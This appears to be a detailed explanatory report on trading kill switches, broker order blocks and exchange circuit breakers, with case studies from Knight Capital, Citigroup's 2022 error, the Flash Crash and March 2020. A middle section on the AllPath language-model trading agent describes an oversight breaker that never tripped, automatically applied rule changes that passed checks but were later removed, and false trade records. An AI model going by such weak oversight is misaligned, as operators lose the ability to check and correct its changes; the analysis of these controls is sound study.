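### Why brokers and exchanges keep their own

A firm's switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, and its managers may hesitate to stop a program that usually makes money. The firm's broker also has reason to step in, because it may have to cover the firm's losses and is responsible for the orders it passes on. EU law therefore requires brokers that give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue to run controls separate from the clients' own. Only the broker may change the limits in these controls, and it must be able to stop all of a client's orders.

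The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations: when the member asks because it can't delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member's trading.

Broker and exchange controls can't replace the firm's own. If an agent trades through three brokers and each allows it a £5 million position, it can build a £15 million position without breaching any broker's limit. An exchange doesn't know what the firm intended, so it may not be able to tell a mistake from a large but deliberate trade.

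### What the law requires

US law sets out order blocks more clearly than kill switches. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue, including those that give customers access.

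*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch or expressly require a broker to cancel orders that have already reached a venue.

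The EU rule is more explicit. Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all venues. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, with the same wording in Article 12. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists a version of the EU article that has applied since January 2018, with no known changes.

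ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they change its kill switch or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that rents an algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. In Britain, the FCA has proposed moving provisions from its rules for trading venues into its handbook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The proposal does not concern Article 12.

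The EU's AI Act does not currently require a kill switch for AI trading, though some vendors claim it does. The Act calls for a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk AI systems, which may be the source of the claim. But ESMA says that the high-risk category currently excludes AI-based algorithmic trading, although officials review the list of high-risk systems every year.

A firm using AI to trade in the EU needs a kill switch, because Article 12 covers all trading algorithms. This applies even if a person approves each order, provided a computer has chosen the price, size or timing.

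Legal duties don't guarantee good controls. The law firm CMS reports in *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* that an FCA review found compliance with the British version of these rules varied significantly among firms that trade their own money.

### Knight Capital had warnings but no procedure

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003.

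The program once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had turned Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check.

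The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held unmatched trades, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

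Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the problem while the program kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code in place, and incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

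Spread over 45 minutes, Knight's $460 million loss comes to about $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved Knight about $409 million. The true loss from the first five minutes may well have been lower, since the attempted repair made the problem worse later on and a smaller position would have been easier to sell.

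Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were accumulating, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion. At a steady rate, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working automatic limit would have tripped in the first second or so.

Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this program. The company paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

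### Citigroup's controls blocked most of a mistaken order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a set of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows what happened to them:

| Stage | What happened | Value remaining |
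|---|---|---|
| Order entry | The trader created 349 orders | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | The system stopped 58 orders | $196bn |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | The trader overrode the warnings and clicked "OK" | $196bn |
| Entry to the trading system | The system rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189bn |
| Controls during trading | The system suspended 242 orders | About $25bn |
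| Cancellation at 09:10 | The trader cancelled the rest | $1.4bn already sold |

The controls and the trader's cancellation stopped more than 99% of the mistaken order. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as it intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares excluding Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

A hard block on the total value of the orders would have stopped all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The London system had hard blocks only on individual orders, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and most of the mistaken orders were below both limits.

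The soft blocks failed because they were easy to dismiss. The trader got 711 warnings in one box, which showed only 18 lines at a time. Only 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The trader could override all the other warnings without scrolling down.

Missing data made the mistake harder to spot. A price feed had failed, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The trader checked one field, saw −58,000,000 and took it for the value of the intended sale. The system's warning about the total value displayed only a message that it couldn't calculate the figure. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining value, about $196 billion.

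Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the COVID pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On the day, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup returned the limit to 5% four days later.

People monitoring the trades did little better. The team that normally watched them was on leave. The team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and was calling other desks to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

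The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 but needed several attempts to cancel, and succeeded at about 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling, Citigroup sold roughly $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes. Luckily, the trader had chosen a program that spread the orders over the day, as a faster one could have sold far more.

The system had suspended 242 of the 284 orders, but no one appears to have treated this as a sign that the whole set was wrong. A switch that tripped when, say, a tenth of a trader's orders were suspended might have caught the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order moved through all of them. The Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

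### What an untripped breaker proves

There is much less evidence about switches for language-model agents. AllPath, the agent in Zhang's study, has run since August 2026 with simulated money at live market prices. Ordinary code monitors prices and carries out the trading rules. Every night, a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to those rules.

For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang, who also operated the system, had to approve these nightly changes. For the next five weeks, until 2 October, the system applied them automatically if they passed the checks in its code. If the account fell too far from its peak, a breaker would make the changes require human approval again, and only a person could reset the breaker. The breaker would not stop trading, so it was not a kill switch in the usual sense.

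The breaker never tripped, and Zhang fairly describes it as "untested by events". The account may never have lost enough to trip it, in which case a broken breaker would have behaved the same way.

Suppose the threshold was 10% and the account had an annual volatility of 20%, with no trend. Zhang gives neither figure, but both would be reasonable for an account that holds shares. A working breaker would then trip in about 21% of five-week periods, while a broken one would never trip. Someone who initially thought the breaker was equally likely to be working or broken should, after five weeks without a trip, put the chance that it was broken at about 56%. The lack of a trip is therefore very weak evidence on its own, and it slightly favours a fault. If the account's records show that it never reached the threshold, the lack of a trip is no evidence either way, and someone would have to trip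 the breaker deliberately to find out whether it works.

In the study, the code checks rejected none of the 56 changes that the system applied automatically. Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules that the model had added this way, typically after eight days. So a rule could pass every automatic check and still not be what the operator wanted, though the removals don't prove that the rules were bad.

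The most serious problems were failures in monitoring and record-keeping, not large losses. All four live strategies were marked "draft" for days, so the system wasn't monitoring them and their stop-losses (rules to sell if the price falls to a set level) were off, though the screens looked normal. On another occasion, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded trades that had never happened. Zhang found both problems by hand.

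## How exchange circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker can stop a market even if every firm's own controls have failed. The United States has one breaker for the whole share market and separate limits for each share. European and London exchanges apply breakers to each share separately, and some futures exchanges pause trading when automatic orders are about to trigger one another in a chain.

### The American breaker for the whole market

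The American breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. It has three levels, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close. The markets convert these percentages into index points every day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a web page for investors. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's levels are:

- 5,580 (Level 1, a 7% fall): trading stops for at least 15 minutes
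- 5,220 (Level 2, a 13% fall): trading stops for at least another 15 minutes
- 4,800 (Level 3, a 20% fall): trading stops for the rest of the day

Levels 1 and 2 work only from 9:30 a.m., when the main session opens in New York, until 3:25 p.m. A fall to 5,580 at 3:24 would stop the market, but the same fall at 3:26 would not. Level 3 has no 3:25 cut-off.

Levels 1 and 2 can each trip only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Suppose the index trips Level 1, recovers to 5,700 after trading resumes, and then falls to 5,300. Trading continues despite this second 7% fall because the next halt is at 5,220. Only falls trigger the breaker, so it would not halt trading if faulty programs bought too much.

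The organisations that combine prices from all the exchanges also watch the index and send the message to halt trading. Each exchange then halts the shares listed on it, according to Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025). Options and futures exchanges halt trading too, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. Otherwise traders could keep selling the market through futures while share trading was halted. The exchanges adopted these common rules in 2012, and the SEC made the New York Stock Exchange's version permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

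All the shares stop together, but they restart one at a time. The exchange where a share is listed collects orders during the halt and holds a reopening auction, which generally picks the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose these orders have arrived by the end of the halt:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price or higher | Shares sellers offer at this price or lower | Shares that would trade |
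|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| $47 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| $46 | 13,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

The auction price is $47, and 8,000 shares trade. A seller who would have accepted $46 still gets $47.

The halt lasts at least fifteen minutes. At the NYSE, each share has an assigned market maker who can run its reopening auction by hand if necessary, which may take longer. On NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, a computer runs the auction within price limits. If it can't find a price inside them, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. A share that hasn't reopened by 3:50 p.m. waits for the closing auction. A halt at 3:24 would end at 3:39 at the earliest, leaving only 11 minutes to reopen.

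Traders can still cancel waiting orders during the halt, so a firm that has found a fault in its program can withdraw the program's orders before they trade in the auction.

### American limits on a single share

A single share can collapse without moving the index much, so a second system, called limit up-limit down, prevents trades at prices too far from a share's recent average. Exchanges created it after the Flash Crash of 2010, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains its full rules.

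The starting point is a reference price, the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. The share may trade only within a band around it:

| Type of share | Previous closing price | Width of band on each side |
|---|---|---|
| In the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index | Above $3 | 5% |
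| Other | Above $3 | 10% |
| Either | $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Either | Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is smaller |

Many exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets but trade like shares, get the same bands as the large companies. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for the large companies and for other shares priced at $3 or less.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $100, so it may trade only between $95 and $105. Heavy selling uses up every offer to buy at $95 or more. The lowest offer to sell is now 4,000 shares at $95. A buyer is willing to pay $94.50, but no exchange may carry out that trade. The share enters what the rules call a limit state, and a 15-second clock starts.

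If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues and the reference price updates at once. If the five-minute average has dropped to $98, the new band runs from $93.10 to $102.90.

If any of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the listing exchange must declare a pause. Trading in the share then stops on every exchange and private venue for at least five minutes, and the listing exchange tries to restart it with an auction. The band doesn't restrict the auction price. If the auction settles at $92, that becomes the new reference price, and the share may trade between $87.40 and $96.60. During the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange holds the closing auction instead of reopening trading.

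Trading can stall without starting the clock. Suppose market makers withdraw, leaving a best offer to buy at $94 and a best offer to sell at $97. No trade can happen at $94 because that price is outside the band, but the clock doesn't start because nobody is offering to sell at the $95 limit. Under the rules, this is a straddle state. The listing exchange may pause the share if its trading looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to.

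The bands also do little about a steady decline, because the reference price follows the share down. If a share falls 1% a minute and trades evenly throughout, its price stays roughly 2.5% to 3.5% below the reference price and never reaches the 5% limit. After an hour, it has lost 45% of its value without triggering a trading pause. If it fell twice as fast, it would hit the limit within minutes. The index breaker instead measures the total fall since the previous day's close, so an index that dropped 1% a minute would trip Level 1 in just over seven minutes.

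### New rules for trading at night

American exchanges scheduled their first overnight sessions for 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. They plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, with a break from 8 to 9 p.m., as ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported. Some brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading between April and June.

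The index breaker covers only the main session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduced a simpler price band for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The band has two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher.

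If a share closed at $100 and fell to $90 by 7:45 p.m. after poor results, it may trade between $72 and $120 that night. For any share that closed at $1 or more, the limits are also at least $3 from the reference prices, so a $10 share can move 30% in either direction.

These limits stay fixed during the night. When a price reaches one, the exchanges block trades beyond it but don't pause trading. The listing exchange may halt the share, but trading in it then can't resume until after 4 a.m., because the exchanges expect too few traders overnight for a proper auction. Using data from an existing overnight venue, the exchanges estimated that the bands would affect about one share or fund a night. They plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones in late 2027.

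The exchanges also had to rewrite the rule for Level 3, which stopped trading for "the remainder of the trading day" after a 20% fall. That wording could have let some exchanges reopen at 9 p.m. that evening. MIAX Pearl (2026), one of the smaller exchanges, changed its rule so that trading can't resume before 4 a.m. on the next trading day, and expected the others to do the same. After a 20% fall on a Friday, trading could restart no earlier than 4 a.m. on Monday. MIAX Pearl thought that large investors, whose views matter most after such a fall, would be slow to take up overnight trading.

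The index breaker and price bands do not apply from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. These periods make up nine and a half of the 23 trading hours and include the times when companies usually publish their results. The exchanges deliberately left the early morning uncovered so that prices could respond fully to news. They can still halt individual shares in either period, but someone has to decide to do so.

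### Volatility auctions in Europe and London

European exchanges, including the London Stock Exchange, usually respond to a sharp move in a share's price by switching the share from continuous trading to an auction for a few minutes. The order that would have caused a trade at an extreme price goes into the auction with all the other orders. These auctions often end at a random moment, which makes it harder for a fast program to place an order at the last instant.

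Most exchanges compare each potential trade with two reference prices. The static reference price is typically the last auction price, and the dynamic one is typically the price of the last trade. For example, if an exchange sets a static limit of 8% and the opening auction priced a share at €50, a trade below €46 or above €54 would breach that limit. If the exchange also sets a dynamic limit of 3%, a trade more than 3% away from the last trade's price would breach the dynamic limit.

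- If the next order would trade at €48.40, the price would jump 3.2% at once. This breaks the dynamic limit, and an auction starts.
- If the price drifts down to €47 and the next order would trade at €45.90, the jump is only 2.3%. But the price would be 8.2% below the opening auction, which breaks the static limit.

The dynamic limit is better at catching a mistyped order, and the static limit catches the gradual slide that the American bands can miss.

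EU law leaves each exchange to set its own percentages, taking into account how easily the asset trades, how the market works and who uses it. In April 2025, ESMA sent the European Commission a draft standard with more detailed principles. Its consultation version called for both static and dynamic limits unless an exchange could convince its regulator that one was enough. The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025) reported that exchanges should also consider an asset's volatility and price level, and base changes on statistical evidence where possible.

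Some respondents to ESMA argued that neither type of limit suits bonds. Dealers mostly negotiate bond prices away from the exchange, so a large jump on the exchange may only mean that the bond hasn't traded there for a while. The final draft allows "other mechanisms" besides halts and price limits, according to CMS's *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

After the 2022 energy crisis, the EU also changed the law so that exchanges must be able to halt trading in an emergency as well as after a large price move. Regulators must be able to step in if an exchange fails to act and trading becomes disorderly. An emergency halt doesn't require the price to reach a threshold, so a European exchange could in principle use one for a faulty program that had not yet moved the price far.

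### Futures pauses that look at stop orders

All of these systems act when a price reaches a limit. Some futures exchanges also have systems that anticipate what will happen next. CME Group, a large American exchange company, calls its version Stop Logic.

A stop order sells if the price falls to a set level, or buys if it rises to one, and one stop order can set off another. Suppose an index future last traded at 6,000, and the order book contains the following:

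| Price | Contracts buyers want | Stop orders to sell that this price would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,995 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,990 | 100 | 150 |
| 5,980 | 100 | 200 |
| 5,960 | 200 | None |

Someone sells 100 contracts at 5,995. This triggers stop orders for another 100, which sell at 5,990 and trigger stop orders for 150 more. Those 150 use up the buyers at 5,980 and some of the buyers at 5,960, and trigger stop orders for the last 200. Sell orders now total 550 contracts, but the buyers in the table want only 500, so the last 50 must sell for less than 5,960, if anyone will buy them.

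The exchange holds the stop orders, so before a chain of them finishes executing, it can work out how far they would move the price. If the price would move more than a set distance, such as 30 points, the exchange pauses trading in that contract for several seconds. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarts trading at a single price. If that price would still be too far away, the exchange can extend the pause.

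Several seconds is long enough for other trading programs, but not most people, to detect the low price and send buy orders. But the exchange can count only the stop orders it holds. If a firm's own software is set to sell at 5,980, the exchange cannot count that order until it arrives.

### What the rules have in common

Apart from emergency and other discretionary halts, exchange circuit breakers respond to prices, or to orders that would soon move them. A 5% drop triggers the same timed response whether the cause is fraud at the company, a mistyped order or a broken model. Circuit breakers also apply to every trader, so a firm can't avoid a pause by saying its system isn't AI.

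Trading usually restarts under preset rules too, often through an auction. Neither the exchange nor its regulator has to certify that the original problem is over.

American exchanges publish their exact thresholds. EU law requires exchanges to publish the principles behind theirs and to report the figures to regulators, so a trader in Europe may not know exactly what threshold will trigger a halt.

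The rules differ most in how far a halt reaches:

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt for the whole share market | Yes, based on the S&P 500 | Not required by EU law | No |
| Limits on a single share | The same on all venues | Each venue sets its own | Each venue sets its own |
| If the main exchange pauses a share | All other venues must stop too | Regulators decide whether others must stop | No automatic stop elsewhere |

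### Britain has no breaker for the whole market

A fall in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, does not automatically stop British share trading, however large the fall. In a crash, many shares might go into auctions within a few minutes of each other, but each would do so because of its own price, and the rest would keep trading. Rival venues could also keep trading a share that the London Stock Exchange had paused.

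The FCA can order an exchange to suspend a share or other asset to protect investors or keep the market orderly. Officials make this decision about particular assets, and it would be hard to make for hundreds of shares during a crash that lasts minutes. The EU's recent changes don't apply in Britain, which left the EU before they were made.

The halt that Breeden raised would therefore be a bigger change in Britain than in the United States. American officials could add a new trigger to a system that already stops shares, options and futures together. Britain would first have to decide who watches the market, who sends the order to stop and which venues must obey it. The American system doesn't cover government bonds or currencies, which trade largely between dealers rather than on exchanges, so a British halt modelled on it would leave out gilts, one of the markets that Hall mentioned to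 MPs as a possible source of risk from AI.

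## What circuit breakers have done in practice

Circuit breakers have worked best when prices fell because buyers had briefly disappeared. They have done little to stop falls caused by bad news, and in New York in 1997 and China in 2016 they may have added to the selling. Researchers disagree about whether pauses calm a market and whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches.

### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

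On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. it sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' official report, which *The Flash Crash* quotes. By 2:45:28, unfilled offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

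*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes what happened next at CME, the exchange company Duffy chaired. In about half a second, several traders sold 1,100 contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points. Some of these sales came from stop orders. One for 150 contracts pushed the price down from 1,062 and triggered others, and a second for 150 took it to 1,056. More stop orders were about to follow, but the six-point move had reached the limit for CME's Stop Logic system, so the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose 3.8% to 1,097 within three minutes.

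The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, even as the market recovered, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. So the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

Duffy had an obvious interest in praising CME's system, but the regulators drew the same lesson in a passage that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted. This is only one event, though, and the price might have turned without a pause. Trading in the largest fund tracking the index did not pause, and its price turned at about the same moment. However, traders who keep the two prices in line may simply have carried the recovery over to the fund.

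Many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, and orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had stopped falling. Duffy blamed the lack of consistent rules across venues.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. At the worst point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 9%, and the first threshold was then 10%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., after which a 20% fall was required.

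### Over a thousand pauses on 24 August 2015

American regulators responded to the Flash Crash by introducing trading pauses for individual shares and funds. The pauses faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent prices down sharply at the opening.

Trading paused 1,278 times that day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all the pauses to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, but the total probably includes pauses in company shares. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported an estimate of more than 1,000 fund pauses, about 85% of the total. Even by that estimate, trading in each affected fund paused more than three times on average.

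Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets. Normally traders prevent this. If a fund holds shares worth $50 and its own price drops to $45, a trader can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep most of the $5 difference. But if a tenth of those shares are paused or haven't opened yet, the trader can't be sure what the fund is worth and can't sell all the shares. The fund might also pause halfway through the trade. Many traders will wait, so the price stays at $45.

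A pause in one share can therefore make other prices less accurate. It is hard to say how much of the damage the pauses caused, because many shares also opened late that morning and SEC staff blamed the opening procedures too.

Late openings can also distort an index, which matters for any halt that depends on one. After that day, the company that calculates the S&P 500 began using prices from across the exchanges.

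### China's breaker lasted four trading days

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole share market on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. It was down 7% by 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day 30 minutes after it opened, and the first halt took up half of that time. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

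*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study by ESMA economists, suggests that investors in an already stressed market may have rushed to sell before the threshold was reached because they feared being unable to sell afterward. This explanation is plausible, but two crashes in one week can't show how far prices would have fallen without a breaker.

Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. Trading first halted at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%. It resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says the consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together. The prospect of an early close may also have encouraged selling after the first halt. SEC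 staff noted that the market had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little sign that buyers had run out.

In both cases, the threshold for closing the market for the rest of the day was less than three percentage points beyond the threshold for a short halt. Today the first two American thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt.

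The exchanges responded to the 1997 halt by raising the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, which is partly why the breaker didn't trip in the Flash Crash. After that crash, they lowered the thresholds to today's levels.

### Four halts in March 2020

The new thresholds had their first real use when COVID-19 reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020, and each time the whole share market stopped for 15 minutes:

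| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the second threshold of 13%. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions.

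The circuit breakers mostly worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The main weakness was in the futures market, where CME staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It found that prices soon became about as steady as on other turbulent days that spring, and that individual shares that hit their price bands after reopening were more likely to be rising than falling. But the group consisted of a financial regulator and the exchanges that operate the breaker, with advice from large trading firms, and it could not observe how the same four mornings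 would have gone without a halt.

The halts didn't stop prices from falling on bad news. On Sunday 15 March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero, and the market still lost 12% the next day.

On three of the four days, S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5% overnight, the most they were allowed to fall. Traders could see that the market would open lower, but the limit kept futures prices from showing how much lower. CME widened the overnight limit to 7% that October, to match the threshold for shares.

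### Crypto had no common halt in October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many separate exchanges, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell by more than 10%. CoinGlass, which tracks crypto trading, counted about $19 billion of positions that exchanges forcibly closed within a day.

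These forced sales are automatic. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's money, so the exchange sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down and brings the next borrower closer to a forced sale, much like a chain of stop orders.

Prices also differed between exchanges. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe that should be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. As with the shares that kept falling in 2010, trading did not pause everywhere at once to let buyers compare prices across exchanges.

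A common halt might not have reduced the losses. The tariff threat was real news, and a borrower who can't sell during a halt may owe more by the end of it. Crypto traders also borrow much more heavily than most shareholders, so the size of the collapse doesn't show what would happen to share prices without a circuit breaker.

### How a coming halt can lower the price

Borrowing is also central to the best-known theory of why breakers can backfire. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which the more optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares, which keeps the price up.

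While the market is open, optimistic investors can sell a little at a time as the price falls. They can't sell during a halt, so anyone with large loans could lose everything before trading resumes. As a halt becomes likely, optimists therefore sell shares to pay off their loans. The buyers are more cautious investors, who will only pay a lower price.

Suppose a share costs £100, trading halts if the price falls to £93, and cautious investors would pay 3% less than optimists. Without a circuit breaker, the optimists set the price, and it takes bad news worth 7% to bring it down to £93. With one, the cautious investors set the price when it reaches the threshold, so the share trades at £93 while the optimists still value it at £95.88. Bad news worth 4.1% is therefore enough to trigger the halt.

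This raises volatility, especially near the threshold, because the price falls £7 on news that would otherwise have lowered it by about £4. It also makes a halt more likely. If the price follows a random walk with a typical daily move of 3%, it has about a 2% chance of falling 7% at some point in the day, but about a one in six chance of falling 4.1%. I invented the 3% gap between the two groups, and a smaller gap would have a smaller effect.

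This pull towards the threshold is called the magnet effect. In Chen and colleagues' model, trading and the risk of large falls also increase as the threshold nears. According to an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), a breaker tends to lower the share price even before a halt is close, because investors know one might come.

An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), says the effect of breakers on investors' welfare depends on why they trade, so the model doesn't imply that breakers are always bad. A halt does harm if it prevents people from passing risks to others who can bear them more easily, but it can do good if most of the trading is irrational speculation.

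Another group of models treats a crash like a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) is one example. An earlier paper with the same title, summarised by Guillaumie and colleagues, found that a halt is most useful when few traders urgently need cash. A halt stops these traders as well as frightened sellers, because the exchange can't tell them apart.

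### Pauses and market quality

Guillaumie and colleagues gathered the broadest evidence on ordinary pauses. They recorded 8,896 of them on 20 European venues between April and December 2016. For about half, they could compare the ten minutes before the pause with the ten minutes after.

Prices were slightly steadier afterwards. The typical deviation from the average price shrank by 0.017% of the price. Trading also cost more, because the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened by 0.034% in the first two minutes and by 0.008% over the full ten. Someone who bought and then sold £10,000 of shares would pay an extra £3.44 in the first two minutes, or 79 pence on average over the ten.

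The auctions seemed to help traders find a price. By the study's estimate, they resolved about a third of the uncertainty that earlier prices couldn't explain, compared with an eighth for routine midday auctions.

A before-and-after comparison makes pauses look more effective than they are, because breakers trip when trading is unusually volatile, and the next ten minutes would often be calmer even without a pause. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe what would have happened without one.

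Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath tried to avoid this problem in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They used Nasdaq order book data and the introduction of pauses for American shares after the Flash Crash. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar group that isn't. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price. But volatility and trading costs rose afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market in the usual sense.

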